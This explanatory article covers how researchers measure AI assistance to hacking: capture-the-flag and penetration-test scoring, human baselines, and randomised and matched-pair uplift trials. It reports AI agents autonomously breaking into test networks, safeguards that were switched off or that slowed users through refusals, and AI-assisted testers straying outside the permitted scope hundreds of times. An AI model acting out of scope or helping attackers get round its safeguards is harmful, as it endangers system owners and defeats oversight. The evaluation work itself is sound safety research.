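# Measuring how much AI helps people hack: human baselines, percentile ranks and small samples

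## What is compared when AI-assisted hacking is measured

Hacking means finding weaknesses in computer systems and using them to get in. Criminals do it, and so do professionals whom companies hire to attack their networks and report what they find. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of this work, including writing code and running commands, so researchers want to know how much they help would-be attackers. Some researchers give people an AI system and record what they achieve with it. Others let the AI system work with little or no human direction, which is called an agent-only run, and compare its result with a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks.

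AI systems have quickly become better at hacking. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, has tracked this ability since 2023. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December, two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off were breaking into a simulated network that had no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded without human help in every run they completed.

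### What counts as success

AI-assisted hacking is usually measured in capture-the-flag contests, or CTFs. Organisers build a set of small puzzles, each with a weakness to find and a hidden secret string, the flag. Submitting the flag proves the solution, so nobody has to judge the work. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, describe a university contest they ran that was harder than most of its kind. It had 17 new challenges, lasted 24 hours, and awarded 300, 500 or 1,000 points for an easy, medium or hard solution. The team with the most points wins, and many contests break ties by speed. Under these weights one hard challenge is worth more than three easy ones, so a points total and a count of solved challenges can rank the same teams differently.

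A CTF challenge tests one skill at a time. An attack chain links many steps, from first access to a final goal such as control of a whole network. Success can mean reaching the goal or getting part of the way there, and the two measures can give very different results. On AISI's 32-step chain "The Last Ones", Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the end in three of ten attempts but completed 22 steps on average, or 69 per cent of the chain. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, half the chain, but never finished. AISI estimates that the chain would take a human about 20 hours, but this figure is not a baseline because it does not come from timing people on the task.

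In an open-ended penetration test, the tester attacks a real system with the owner's permission and reports any weaknesses they find, with no flag to capture and no fixed last step. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Together, the professionals found 49 distinct valid weaknesses. Two of these appeared in most participants' reports, but most of the others appeared in only one or two. Nobody knows how many weaknesses the network had in total, so a solve rate can't be calculated.

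Lin and colleagues call the assessment of such work "inherently subjective" and use a points formula. Each finding's score is a severity weight (8 for critical, then 5, 3, 2 and 1 for lower severities) plus a technical complexity score, which is the difficulty of detecting the weakness plus the difficulty of exploiting it. If the tester confirms the weakness but does not exploit it, the formula subtracts a fifth of the exploit difficulty instead of adding all of it. For example, if both difficulties were 5, a critical finding would score 18 points when exploited and 12 when only confirmed.

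Under this formula, the better version of ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent, came second with 95.2 points, behind one professional with 111.4. The paper lists severity and complexity points separately, and the following re-rankings use those figures but are not the paper's. By severity alone, ARTEMIS stays second and the winning professional drops to fourth. By complexity alone, the professional stays first and ARTEMIS drops to third. The headline result that an agent beat nine of ten professionals therefore depends partly on how Lin and colleagues combined the points.

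### Three questions that reports mix up

Uplift is the change in people's performance on a task caused by access to AI. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is a misnomer, because some studies find that AI access does not improve performance at all. Measuring uplift requires a control group of similar people who work without the AI being tested.

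A different comparison is between an AI agent working alone and people working without AI. No person meaningfully uses the AI in this case, so the result doesn't directly measure how much it would help someone.

Competitions can also show whether AI-assisted teams, which work with an AI system and can direct it, do better than human-only teams. Because teams usually choose whether to use AI, a difference between the two groups is not necessarily uplift.

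All the scores in this table are invented. Everyone works on the same 20 challenges.

| Who works on the challenges | How they came to have AI or not | Average number solved |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals without AI | By lot | 4 |
| Individuals with an AI chatbot | By lot | 5 |
| AI agent on its own | No people involved | 12 |
| Human-only teams | Own choice | 14 |
| AI-assisted teams | Own choice | 11 |

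Uplift is only one challenge, though it could also be reported as 25 per cent. The agent alone solves three times as many challenges as an unaided individual but fewer than the human-only teams, so even the agent-only result depends on which people it is compared with. The AI-assisted teams also do worse than the human-only teams.

That last result could occur even if AI helped the teams that used it. Suppose that weaker teams were more eager to use AI, and that they would have solved nine challenges without it. AI then helped them solve two more, but they started five behind the other teams, which leaves the observed gap of minus three. An analyst who sees only the scores of 11 and 14 cannot separate the effect of AI from the difference in the teams' starting ability, because nobody observes how the AI-assisted teams would have done without AI.

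The gap between the chatbot users and the agent has a real counterpart in two studies from RAND, an American research organisation. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, found mostly statistically insignificant uplift among people who had AI models from 2025. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with little guidance. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than 20 dollars in total. The two results can both be right, but the second study changed both the models and how they were used, so comparing the studies does not show how much the human users limited what the older models could do.

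Tang and colleagues have better evidence on that point, since their people and agents faced the same challenges in the same period. Of the 95 players in their contest, 41 joined the study and had an AI assistant. The best of 12 agent configurations cost $96.32 to run and collected 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place. The researchers conclude from the chat logs that the players often held the AI back by writing poor prompts and leaving out context the model needed, whereas the agents wrote their own prompts. Many of the players the best agent outscored also had AI, so the result doesn't compare an agent with unaided people.

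### What developers and governments do with the answers

These numbers inform decisions about whether and how to release a model. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, that laws in New York and California require public reporting of safety evaluations, and that developers have tied their own safety commitments to test results. Decision-makers usually want to know whether a model gives attackers meaningful help they could not get elsewhere, so the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to look for bottlenecks in an attack where AI could provide meaningful uplift.

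Other thresholds do not involve a human user. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) places one of its models at this level for the first time. A trial that found no uplift among novices could not have shown that the model was below this level, because the rating depends on what the model can do alone. The rating also does not measure how many more people can now mount an attack. Aguirre and colleagues want regulators to make developers report potential uplift as well.

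A benchmark score alone does not show how a model compares with people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, gives the example of a model that scores 60 per cent. Readers cannot tell from that number what the result means for real-world risk. Any computer science student might be able to match it, or only a few hundred people in the world might. AISI reports that Mythos Preview succeeds 73 per cent of the time on expert-level CTF tasks. The label "expert-level" shows how hard AISI considers the tasks, but not how often human experts solve them. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that readers cannot fully interpret a claim when they would expect a human baseline and the paper has none.

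*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring tasks by how many people could do them. Each task gets a level equal to −log<sub>B</sub>(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would succeed and B is a base fitted to human test data. If B is 10, a task that one person in a thousand can do is at level 3. This unit is attractive for hacking because the number of capable people is close to what policymakers worry about, but p is hard to estimate. The paper starts from school and reasoning tests and uses a language model to extrapolate from the people who took them to everyone else. For hacking, somebody would first have to collect comparable human results.

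### How good the human baselines are

Most human baselines in AI research are weaker than the claims that rest on them. The main evidence comes from *Position*, a 2025 paper by Wei, Paskov and colleagues for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They reviewed the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation and drew from it a checklist of recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting baselines. They then used the checklist to review 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which chatbots run. They conclude that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure differences between people and AI.

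Romero and colleagues, including Wei, list the recurring faults the review documented: small samples, participants chosen because they were easy to reach, different test items for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty. The review was not specifically about hacking, but each fault has an obvious equivalent in hacking studies. A university security club is easy to recruit but sets a different baseline from a group of professional penetration testers. A handful of volunteers may happen to include one exceptionally skilled person.

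When an AI agent and people attempt different test items, equal scores can hide a large gap in performance. Suppose an agent attempts 20 challenges and solves 12, while people, to save money, attempt only the ten easiest and solve six. Both score 60 per cent. If the agent's 12 solutions include all ten of the easy challenges, it scores 100 per cent on the items they share, compared with 60 per cent for people.

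Test conditions matter as much as test items. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for testing general AI abilities, recommends giving people and AI the same instructions, response format and tools. Lin and colleagues partly did this by giving agents and professionals the same kind of virtual machine and counting only the first ten of ARTEMIS's 16 hours, to match the working time they had asked of the professionals. But the professional who came first had done a lot of scouting from outside before receiving the machine. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also calls for a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This is sensible for general abilities but would probably be useless for hard hacking tasks, because nearly all of those adults would score zero.

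As for what the checklist asks of researchers, McCaslin and colleagues take over many of its underlying recommendations:

- Choose the number of participants with a power calculation, which works out in advance how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.
- Plan recruitment so that it does not favour one sort of person.
- Adapt the test so that people can use it, and disclose any change that makes it differ from the AI's version.
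- Give participants suitable time, tools and incentives. Unmotivated people set a low bar, which makes the AI look more dangerous than it is.
- Report human and AI results with the same statistics and with a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval: the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result, given the sample size.

Reporting is still incomplete in at least one related field. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that handle images and text, and found a human baseline in 49 of them. Only one stated a time limit for its human participants. Some of the others may have set a limit without reporting it, but an unreported limit doesn't help readers compare speeds.

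STREAM's items on human baselines overlap with much of the checklist but concern only disclosure. Under STREAM, a developer should report who took part and how it recruited them, their scores and the uncertainty in those scores, how their test differed from the AI's, and what time, resources and incentives they had. If an evaluation has no human baseline, the developer should explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as a threshold set by a panel of experts.

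## Assigning people to work with and without AI

A person can attempt a challenge for the first time only once, either with AI or without it. Every uplift trial therefore has to compare attempts made with AI to attempts made without it by the same people on different challenges, by a separate group, or by partners with similar backgrounds. Researchers have tried all three comparisons in hacking, and in each one they can mistake different factors for uplift.

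### Testing the same people twice

While developing its Llama 3 models, Meta tested 62 employee volunteers twice (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*). Half were experts in offensive security, and the other half had technical backgrounds but were not security experts. Everyone first spent an hour on a hacking challenge in which they could use search engines but not a language model. They then spent an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty, and the researchers encouraged them to use Llama 3 405B as a chatbot. The researchers recorded how many phases of the attack each person completed and how long each phase took.

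With the model, novices completed 22 per cent more phases and took about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6 per cent fewer phases but were nearly two minutes faster on each. Neither group's change in phases completed was statistically significant, because individual results varied so much that chance could easily have produced differences of this size. No novice finished a whole challenge in either hour, so counting finished challenges would have shown no change for novices. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent.

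This design largely cancels out differences in ability between people, because a strong hacker is strong in both hours. If scores have a standard deviation of σ and a person's two scores have a correlation of ρ, a textbook formula gives the average difference for n people a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. With two unrelated groups of n people each, the difference between the groups' averages has a variance of 2σ²/n. If ρ were 0.75, an invented figure, testing 62 people twice would be as precise as comparing two groups of 248 people each.

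Measuring the difference precisely doesn't help if it includes more than the effect of AI. If everyone has AI in the second session, on the second challenge, the measured difference is u + s + t, where u is the uplift from AI, s is the effect of being in a second session, and t is the amount by which the second challenge is easier. No analysis of the scores can separate the three. If the average rises from 2.0 phases to 2.4, AI might have contributed nothing and practice might explain the whole rise, or AI might have added 0.8 phases while tiredness and a harder challenge took away 0.4.

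Wan and colleagues name several such problems. Participants could reuse approaches they had learned an hour earlier, which would make the model look more helpful. Some may have had to hurry if the second hour ran into scheduled meetings, which would make the model look less helpful. Some hesitated to interrupt the model's answers because they wanted the observers to have the complete output. One answer reproduced in the paper took 37 seconds to generate, so waiting could use up a substantial part of an hour.

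A better version of the design varies both the order and the challenge. It splits participants at random into four groups of equal size:

| First hour | Second hour | Score with AI minus score without |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge A without AI | Challenge B with AI | u + s + t |
| Challenge B without AI | Challenge A with AI | u + s − t |
| Challenge A with AI | Challenge B without AI | u − s − t |
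| Challenge B with AI | Challenge A without AI | u − s + t |

The average of the last column is u, so the session and challenge effects cancel. But people who have AI in the first hour may learn something from it that they use in the unaided second hour, which would raise their unaided scores and shrink the measured uplift. A longer break between sessions would not fix this unless they forgot what they had learned.

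### Separate groups chosen at random

If each person works only with AI or only without it, no second session can distort the result, and everyone can attempt the same challenges. But the two groups then contain different people. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in qualities that nobody measured, such as persistence. Any single assignment can still put more of the stronger hackers in one group, particularly in a small trial.

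The RAND trial that the UK's AISI commissioned used this design. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave half of 157 participants access to AI and put the other half in control groups. The challenges formed three attack chains and covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots and had eight hours, according to Sperisen and colleagues. The trial studied attackers below expert level, so its skill tiers separated novices from "technical participants", some of whom had a cybersecurity background.

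On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody in either condition finished the harder chains. The uplift estimates for finishing a chain were generally not statistically significant in any tier. If half of the 157 participants were novices, each condition would have had about 39 of them, and an 18-point difference would amount to seven people.

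The difference between 18 and 5 is even harder to estimate precisely than either number. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for running randomised controlled trials (RCTs) with AI. According to one, testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times the sample needed to test the effect itself.

The factor of four comes from doubling the variance twice. With N participants, half of them using AI, the estimated uplift has a variance of 4σ²/N. An estimate from a tier with half the participants has twice that variance, 8σ²/N. Subtracting one tier's uplift from the other's adds their variances, giving 16σ²/N. By this calculation, which is not RAND's, it would take 628 people to compare uplift between two equal tiers as precisely as a study of 157 people measures overall uplift. Aguirre and colleagues accordingly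 call their evidence for greater uplift among novices limited.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than an equal boost on every task. Added motivation may matter less for a criminal who expects to make money than for a volunteer who might give up after a frustrating hour. Records of when people were working and when they were idle could help distinguish the effect of skills from that of motivation. The 2026 guidelines recommend collecting these records because AI access may itself increase effort.

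Results for later questions are easy to misread, because the people who reach them are no longer a random sample. Suppose each condition has 100 novices, 30 of them strong. Without AI, only the strong ones pass the first question. With AI, 30 weaker ones pass too. AI doesn't help with the second question, which half of the strong novices and a tenth of the weaker ones can answer. Among people who reach it, the success rate is 50 per cent without AI (15 of 30) and 30 per cent with it (18 of 60). AI appears to make people worse at the second question, but the rate is lower only because AI helped weaker people reach it. Randomisation supports comparing everyone in each condition, which gives 15 per cent without AI and 18 per cent with it.

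Researchers can also reduce chance differences between the groups before a trial starts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends first measuring participants' security expertise and skill with AI. For trials with fewer than 500 participants, it recommends then putting similar people into blocks and randomising within each block. In a block of four, for instance, two people get AI and two do not, so neither group can end up with most of the experts.

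### Matched pairs

The smallest possible block has two people. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with penetration-testing experience and used résumés and project records to sort them into four levels of experience. They then formed 20 pairs of people with similar backgrounds, giving secondary consideration to experience with language models, and randomly gave AI to one member of each pair. Each condition had three people at the top level, ten at the second, six at the third and one at the lowest.

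Everyone had eight hours to test a copy of the same purpose-built network, which had one zone open to the outside and three internal zones behind it. They knew only an entry address and which parts they had permission to test. The AI group could use Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The control group could not use any language model.

Because the task had no flags, the researchers checked each reported weakness against evidence from the test. They pooled the valid findings from all participants into a catalogue of 128, and two experts independently rated the severity of each. The experts agreed on 115, and a third expert joined them to settle the rest. Each finding earned 1 to 8 points under Lin and colleagues' severity weights, without their extra points for complexity. Pooling meant that a finding earned the same points whether or not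 the person who reported it had AI.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 |
| Mean number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| People with a finding in the internal zones | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| People who tested systems outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The best tester in the study worked without AI. That person's 158 points were almost 30 per cent of the control group's total, and the other 19 testers in the group averaged just under 20 points (calculated from the published means, not reported in the paper). With scores this uneven, a comparison of means depends heavily on which group a few exceptional people are assigned to.

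Yu and colleagues therefore used a sign test, which counts only who was ahead in each pair. The member with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20. If AI made no difference to anyone, the random draw alone would decide whether the higher scorer in a pair was the one with AI. Each pair would be like a fair coin toss. The probability of a split at least as lopsided as 18 to 2, in either direction, is:

p = 2 × (190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 422 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0004

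The numbers in brackets count the ways the AI members could win exactly 18, 19 or 20 of the pairs. The factor of two is there because 18 wins for the unaided members would have been just as surprising. The AI members also reported more valid findings in 18 pairs. Running two tests makes a false positive more likely, so the researchers applied the Holm correction, which here doubles the p-value to about 0.0008.

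That is strong evidence even by the standard in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which sets a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects instead of the usual 0.05. With 20 pairs, the people working with AI would need to win at least 17 to meet the stricter threshold and 15 to meet the usual one.

A sign test counts a one-point lead the same as a hundred-point lead, so one brilliant participant can't decide the result, but the test also doesn't estimate the size of the uplift. The trial fits most of the guidelines' template for stating a claim completely. Among people with penetration-testing experience working on one network, access to Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash raised the mean score by 39.2 points over eight hours, compared with no language model. The template also calls for a confidence interval around the 39.2, which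 the paper's main results do not include.

People in the same pair can still differ in ability. Unaided scores had a median of 13 and a maximum of 158, and four levels based on résumés are unlikely to capture such differences. The comparison is fair because the more able person in each pair was as likely to get AI as to go without. If the person keener to use AI in each of the 20 pairs had been allowed to take it, the comparison would have had the same problem as competitions in which teams choose whether to use AI. Good matching also makes the comparison more precise by raising the correlation ρ in the earlier formula.

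The trial's 20 AI users also all used the same model on the same network. Of the 13 who got into the internal zones, 12 went through the same entry point. Two unaided participants got in by another route, which did not work for anyone with AI. The unaided group also made 16 distinct findings that the AI group missed, including one critical and ten high-severity findings. A model that approached this network differently might do much better or worse, and adding more pairs would not reveal that.

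Yu and colleagues also ran the same AI setup once on its own, for the same length of time. It produced 22 valid findings and 76 points, more than the average for people using it, but never got into the internal zones. They take this to suggest that people and models together can get further than either can alone. The records contain some direct evidence for this. One participant saw that progress had stalled and told the model to return to a different target, and it then got further into the network. When the agent ran on its own, it kept working on the target where that participant had been stuck.

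But one run is very little evidence to compare with results from 20 people. Even if the agent alone could get inside 65 per cent of the time, as often as the people using it did, a single run would still have a 35 per cent chance of failing. Several more runs would have taken little effort compared with recruiting participants, and would have shown whether the failure was typical.

### Choices that affect the measured uplift

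Even a randomised trial measures only the difference between the two conditions researchers choose. The control group in Meta's trial had search engines, RAND's had no AI tools, and Yu and colleagues' had no language model. Comparing AI with no AI makes sense for measuring what AI adds altogether. A company deciding whether to release a new model may learn more by giving the control group the older models that attackers can already use. The measured uplift would probably be smaller, and it would be closer to the effect of the release.

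Control participants may also use AI when they are not supposed to. Paskov and colleagues point out that AI is now so common in everyday work that control groups are harder to define and to keep separate. Suppose AI adds 20 percentage points for anyone who uses it. If 90 per cent of the AI group and 25 per cent of the control group use it, the measured difference is 20 × (0.90 − 0.25), or 13 points.

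*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting such a difference as the main result, with everyone counted in the group they were randomly assigned to (an intention-to-treat analysis). Researchers who have tracked actual AI use can then divide the 13 points by the difference in use between the groups, 0.65, to recover the 20 points. This division is valid only if being assigned to the AI group affects results solely through AI use. It would give the wrong answer if, for example, control participants became discouraged because they weren't assigned to use AI. Excluding the people who broke the rules is not a solution, because they may well have been the ones who were struggling.

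People with the same access to AI can also differ in how well they use it. Tang and colleagues found that contest players with little CTF experience but a lot of AI experience achieved competitive scores, while players with moderate CTF experience who were new to AI solved few challenges. The study did not assign these skills at random, so other differences between the players could explain the results. In the matched-pairs trial, the heaviest user of the model used 35 times as many tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) as the lightest. Heavier users tended to score higher, but people with similar use often had very different results.

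If a trial first trains participants to use AI, it measures how much AI helps practised users. Without training, it measures how much AI helps people with today's ordinary skill at using it, and that result may go out of date as people improve. Training can also bias the result if only the AI group gets a tutorial and the tutorial includes hacking examples, because some of the uplift may then come from the tutorial. Giving both groups the same hacking instruction would avoid this.

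Safeguards can limit how much a capable model helps. In RAND's trial, half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 per cent of that half needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues say the refusals made participants less efficient. Yu and colleagues chose their setup partly because it would do authorised penetration testing without frequent interruptions. Testing with safeguards on estimates how much AI helps people who use a product as sold, while testing without them is more informative about attackers who can get around safeguards or who have a model without any.

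Safeguards can also change during a trial. Paskov and colleagues class this, along with model updates, as a problem specific to language models that ordinary trial methods do not handle well. A participant in January may be using a different product from a participant the previous September, even if it has the same name. If the developer allows it, fixing the model version for the whole trial prevents this.

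A time limit can create uplift or hide it. If a task takes people three hours with AI and seven without, nobody finishes within a one-hour limit, so there is no measurable uplift. With a five-hour limit, everyone with AI finishes and nobody else does, so uplift is 100 percentage points. With an eight-hour limit, everyone finishes and uplift in completion is zero again. Meta's volunteers had one hour per challenge, so their results give little evidence of what they could have done with the model in a day.

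Partial credit, such as points for each phase or finding, can detect help from AI even when nobody finishes the task, but a higher score may come mainly from trivial findings. In the matched-pairs trial, high and critical findings account for 78 per cent of the difference in mean scores, so the gain did not come mainly from trivial weaknesses, although low-severity findings rose more steeply than serious ones.

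Claims need checking here too. People with AI submitted 411 candidate findings, and the control group submitted 139. After experts removed unsupported and overlapping claims, about 306 and 112 remained, which made the AI group's lead proportionally a little smaller. People with AI left the permitted scope 505 times and the control group did so eight times, but neither group lost points for it. A client paying for a penetration test would care about these violations. Criminals have no permitted scope, so deducting points would make less sense when estimating how much AI adds to their abilities.

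### Why one trial found little and the other found much

The RAND trial and the matched-pairs trial both appeared in 2026, but they differ in almost everything that could affect uplift:

| | Aguirre and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 157 novices and technical people | 40 people with penetration-testing experience |
| AI | 2025 models as chatbots | Coding agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
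| Refusals | Half of AI users had at least one | Setup chosen to avoid frequent interruptions |
| Time allowed | Eight hours | Eight hours |
| Task | Three attack chains | One open-ended penetration test |
| Main result | Completion of a whole chain | Points for every valid finding |
| Comparison | Separate random groups | Random assignment within pairs |

The number of hours is the same in both trials, so it cannot explain the difference by itself. Part of the contrast comes from how people summarise the results. "Statistically insignificant" means RAND could not rule out zero uplift, and an 18-point gain among novices would matter if it were real. Almost everyone failed the harder chains, so those could hardly have shown uplift. In the other trial, all 40 participants got into at least the outermost zone, and the points system could record whatever they found there.

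Scoring probably doesn't explain everything, though. Getting into the internal zones was also a demanding yes-or-no goal, and 65 per cent of people with AI managed it, compared with 15 per cent of those without. This 50-point gap is much larger than RAND's 18-point gap, although the two goals were not equally difficult.

The AI tools are an obvious possible explanation. A chatbot user has to understand each suggestion, carry it out and report the result, whereas a coding agent can run the commands itself. The agent-only run's 76 points and RAND's own later success with agents on the same challenges are consistent with this explanation. But a newer model in a chat window might have produced much of the same gain.

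The effect of the participants' experience is less clear. Experienced testers may be better at directing an agent and noticing its mistakes, which would increase uplift, but their own skill could also leave less for AI to add. In both Meta's and RAND's trials, the more skilled group gained less from AI, or even did slightly worse with it. But experienced people in the matched-pairs trial made large gains, possibly because the agent was useful to people at every skill level. Refusals slowed RAND's participants down, but we can't tell from that how many more would have finished a chain without them.

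These two studies differ in their participants, AI tools, safeguards, tasks and scoring. To isolate the effect of the tool, researchers could randomly give similar people either a chatbot or a coding agent, keeping the model, safeguards, task and scoring the same. A third group without AI would show how much uplift each tool gives.

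## Sorting participants by skill

Even a trial with those three groups would give one average for each tool, and an average can hide large differences between participants. Suppose that with AI, novices each solve three more challenges but experts each solve one fewer, because experts waste time checking bad suggestions. The four invented trials below differ only in whom they recruit.

| Novices | Experts | Average uplift in challenges solved |
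|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | +2.2 |
| 50% | 50% | +1.0 |
| 25% | 75% | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | −0.6 |

If p is the share of novices, the average is 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1. AI's effect on each novice is the same in every row, as is its effect on each expert, but the average changes sign because p changes. In the third trial, researchers would report no uplift even though AI changed everyone's score.

Reporting each skill tier separately avoids this problem. It also lets readers calculate the average for another mix of skill levels, such as the one they expect among real attackers. In Meta's trial, the estimated effects for novices and experts were in opposite directions, though neither was statistically significant.

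### Deciding who is a novice

The easiest way to set tiers is to ask people how good they are. But people judge themselves against those they know, so the best player in a student club may claim to be an expert while a professional with brilliant colleagues may not. The labels also mean different things in different studies. In *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who analyse software, the self-described novices had two years' experience on average and the experts had six. Another study might call people novices only if they have no experience.

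Job titles are easier to check but may have little to do with hacking. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, and 64 of them did not work in security-related roles. Sorting by job title could put all 64 among the novices. It could also count a security manager as an expert even if they write policies and have not attacked a network for years. The résumés and project records that Yu and colleagues used in their trial are closer to actual practice, but they show what people have worked on rather than how well they did it.

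A certificate shows that somebody passed a particular exam at a particular time. Exams cost money and employers don't always require them, so the lack of a certificate is weak evidence of low skill.

Past contest results measure hacking directly, but they are usually recorded for teams rather than individuals. In the campus contest that Tang and colleagues ran, one member of a high-scoring three-person team earned 60 per cent of its points, despite having been to only one earlier contest. Of the ten highest individual scorers in the study, eight had been to two or fewer, and four of them were competing for the first time. Past rankings would have given researchers little or no information about those eight.

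Players may also have earned recent rankings with help from AI. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*, a white paper on security contests, reports that practitioners increasingly doubt that traditional formats can still measure individual skill. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), who studied contests built around language models, write that educators still lack validated ways to design and evaluate contests that allow people to work with AI.

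The remaining option is a pre-test, in which everyone attempts the same tasks without AI before the trial. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted software repair, screens freelance developers with two training tasks and excludes from the analysis anyone who passes neither. With more tasks, researchers could use the scores to sort participants into tiers.

An unaided pre-test is probably the best of the five methods for an uplift trial, because it measures relevant performance under known conditions. But a short test covers few skills, and luck affects the scores. Taking the test may also change how people behave afterwards. For example, a novice who has just failed five tasks may give up sooner in the trial. Blackwell and colleagues, writing about political experiments, cite evidence that questions asked beforehand can influence participants, sometimes for weeks.

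Any sorting errors tend to blur the difference between tiers. In the invented trials, novices gain three challenges and experts lose one, a gap of four. Suppose a fifth of the people in each tier belong in the other:

- Novice tier: 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2
- Expert tier: 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2

The gap shrinks to 2.4. If half the people in each tier belonged in the other, it would vanish.

Researchers can try to reduce such errors by combining several characteristics into a prediction of each person's unaided score. *Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments* (Abadie, Chingos and West, 2018) shows that this can introduce a different bias if researchers fit the prediction to the control group's results and then use it to sort the same people. A control participant who scores badly by chance lowers the prediction for everyone with a similar background, including that participant.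 Unlucky control participants therefore tend to land in the low tier, which makes AI look more helpful there than it is, while lucky ones tend to land in the high tier, which makes AI look less helpful there. A hacking trial could seem to show that AI helps novices most even if it helps everyone equally. Researchers can avoid this bias by fitting the prediction to data from other people.

### Novices who caught up with experts

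Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code. In a study they presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Basque and colleagues recruited 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts. Each person analysed two programs, one with AI and one without. The researchers randomised the order of the programs and which one came with AI.

Participants explained in writing how someone could obtain a hidden flag, and two researchers scored each explanation out of eight. The comprehension rate was the score divided by the minutes spent. The study recorded 109 hours of work and 1,517 interactions with AI.

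AI raised the novices' average rate from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.03). Basque and colleagues report a 98.55 per cent improvement, which must come from unrounded averages, because the rounded figures give 75 per cent. Experts improved only slightly, and their change was not significant. Novices with AI did not differ significantly from experts, whether or not the experts had AI.

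Not all of the novices caught up, though. A group's average can reach the expert level while many of its members are still far below it. Of the ten people with the highest rates when using AI, five were novices and five were experts. Of the ten with the lowest rates, nine were novices. In total, 14 of the 24 novices were in the top or bottom ten, compared with six of the 24 experts.

A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean deeper understanding either, because participants decided when to stop. Someone who scores three points in 40 minutes has a higher rate (0.075 points per minute) than someone who scores four in 80 minutes (0.05), despite understanding less of the program. The 98 per cent gain in points per minute could therefore come partly from people finishing sooner.

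Experts also worked differently with AI, although their average stayed steady. They spent less time on four functions that used well-known algorithms and more time on two that used custom ones. Some participants also lost time to false leads, and three reported a nonexistent weakness that AI had suggested. A summary by EURECOM, one of the institutions behind the study, compares the experts' results with those of a 2025 trial by METR, which evaluates AI. In that trial, experienced open-source developers were 19 per cent slower when they could use AI.

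Basque and colleagues tried to check whether the self-described experts were better by comparing unaided work. They report average scores of 4.79 for experts and 3.12 for novices. But averaging the scores in the paper's performance table, which covers sessions with and without AI, gives the same figures. The paper's check also gives a rate of 0.06 for novices, while the paper elsewhere reports 0.04 for their unaided work. The paper does not make these comparisons, but they suggest that the check included AI-assisted sessions by mistake. If so, it probably understates the gap in unaided ability, since AI helped novices more.

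The expert result is limited evidence about current AI because the tools were older. Participants worked in 2024 and 2025 with models such as GPT-4o, mostly by clicking on a function and asking for a summary or better names. The experienced testers in Yu and colleagues' trial, who had a newer coding agent, gained much more.

### Measuring skill with AI separately

Someone can be good at hacking and bad at directing an AI system, or the reverse. If the security experts in a trial also have more practice with AI, researchers may mistake the effect of that practice for an effect of security knowledge. If researchers record both skills, they can compare experts and novices who are equally experienced with AI.

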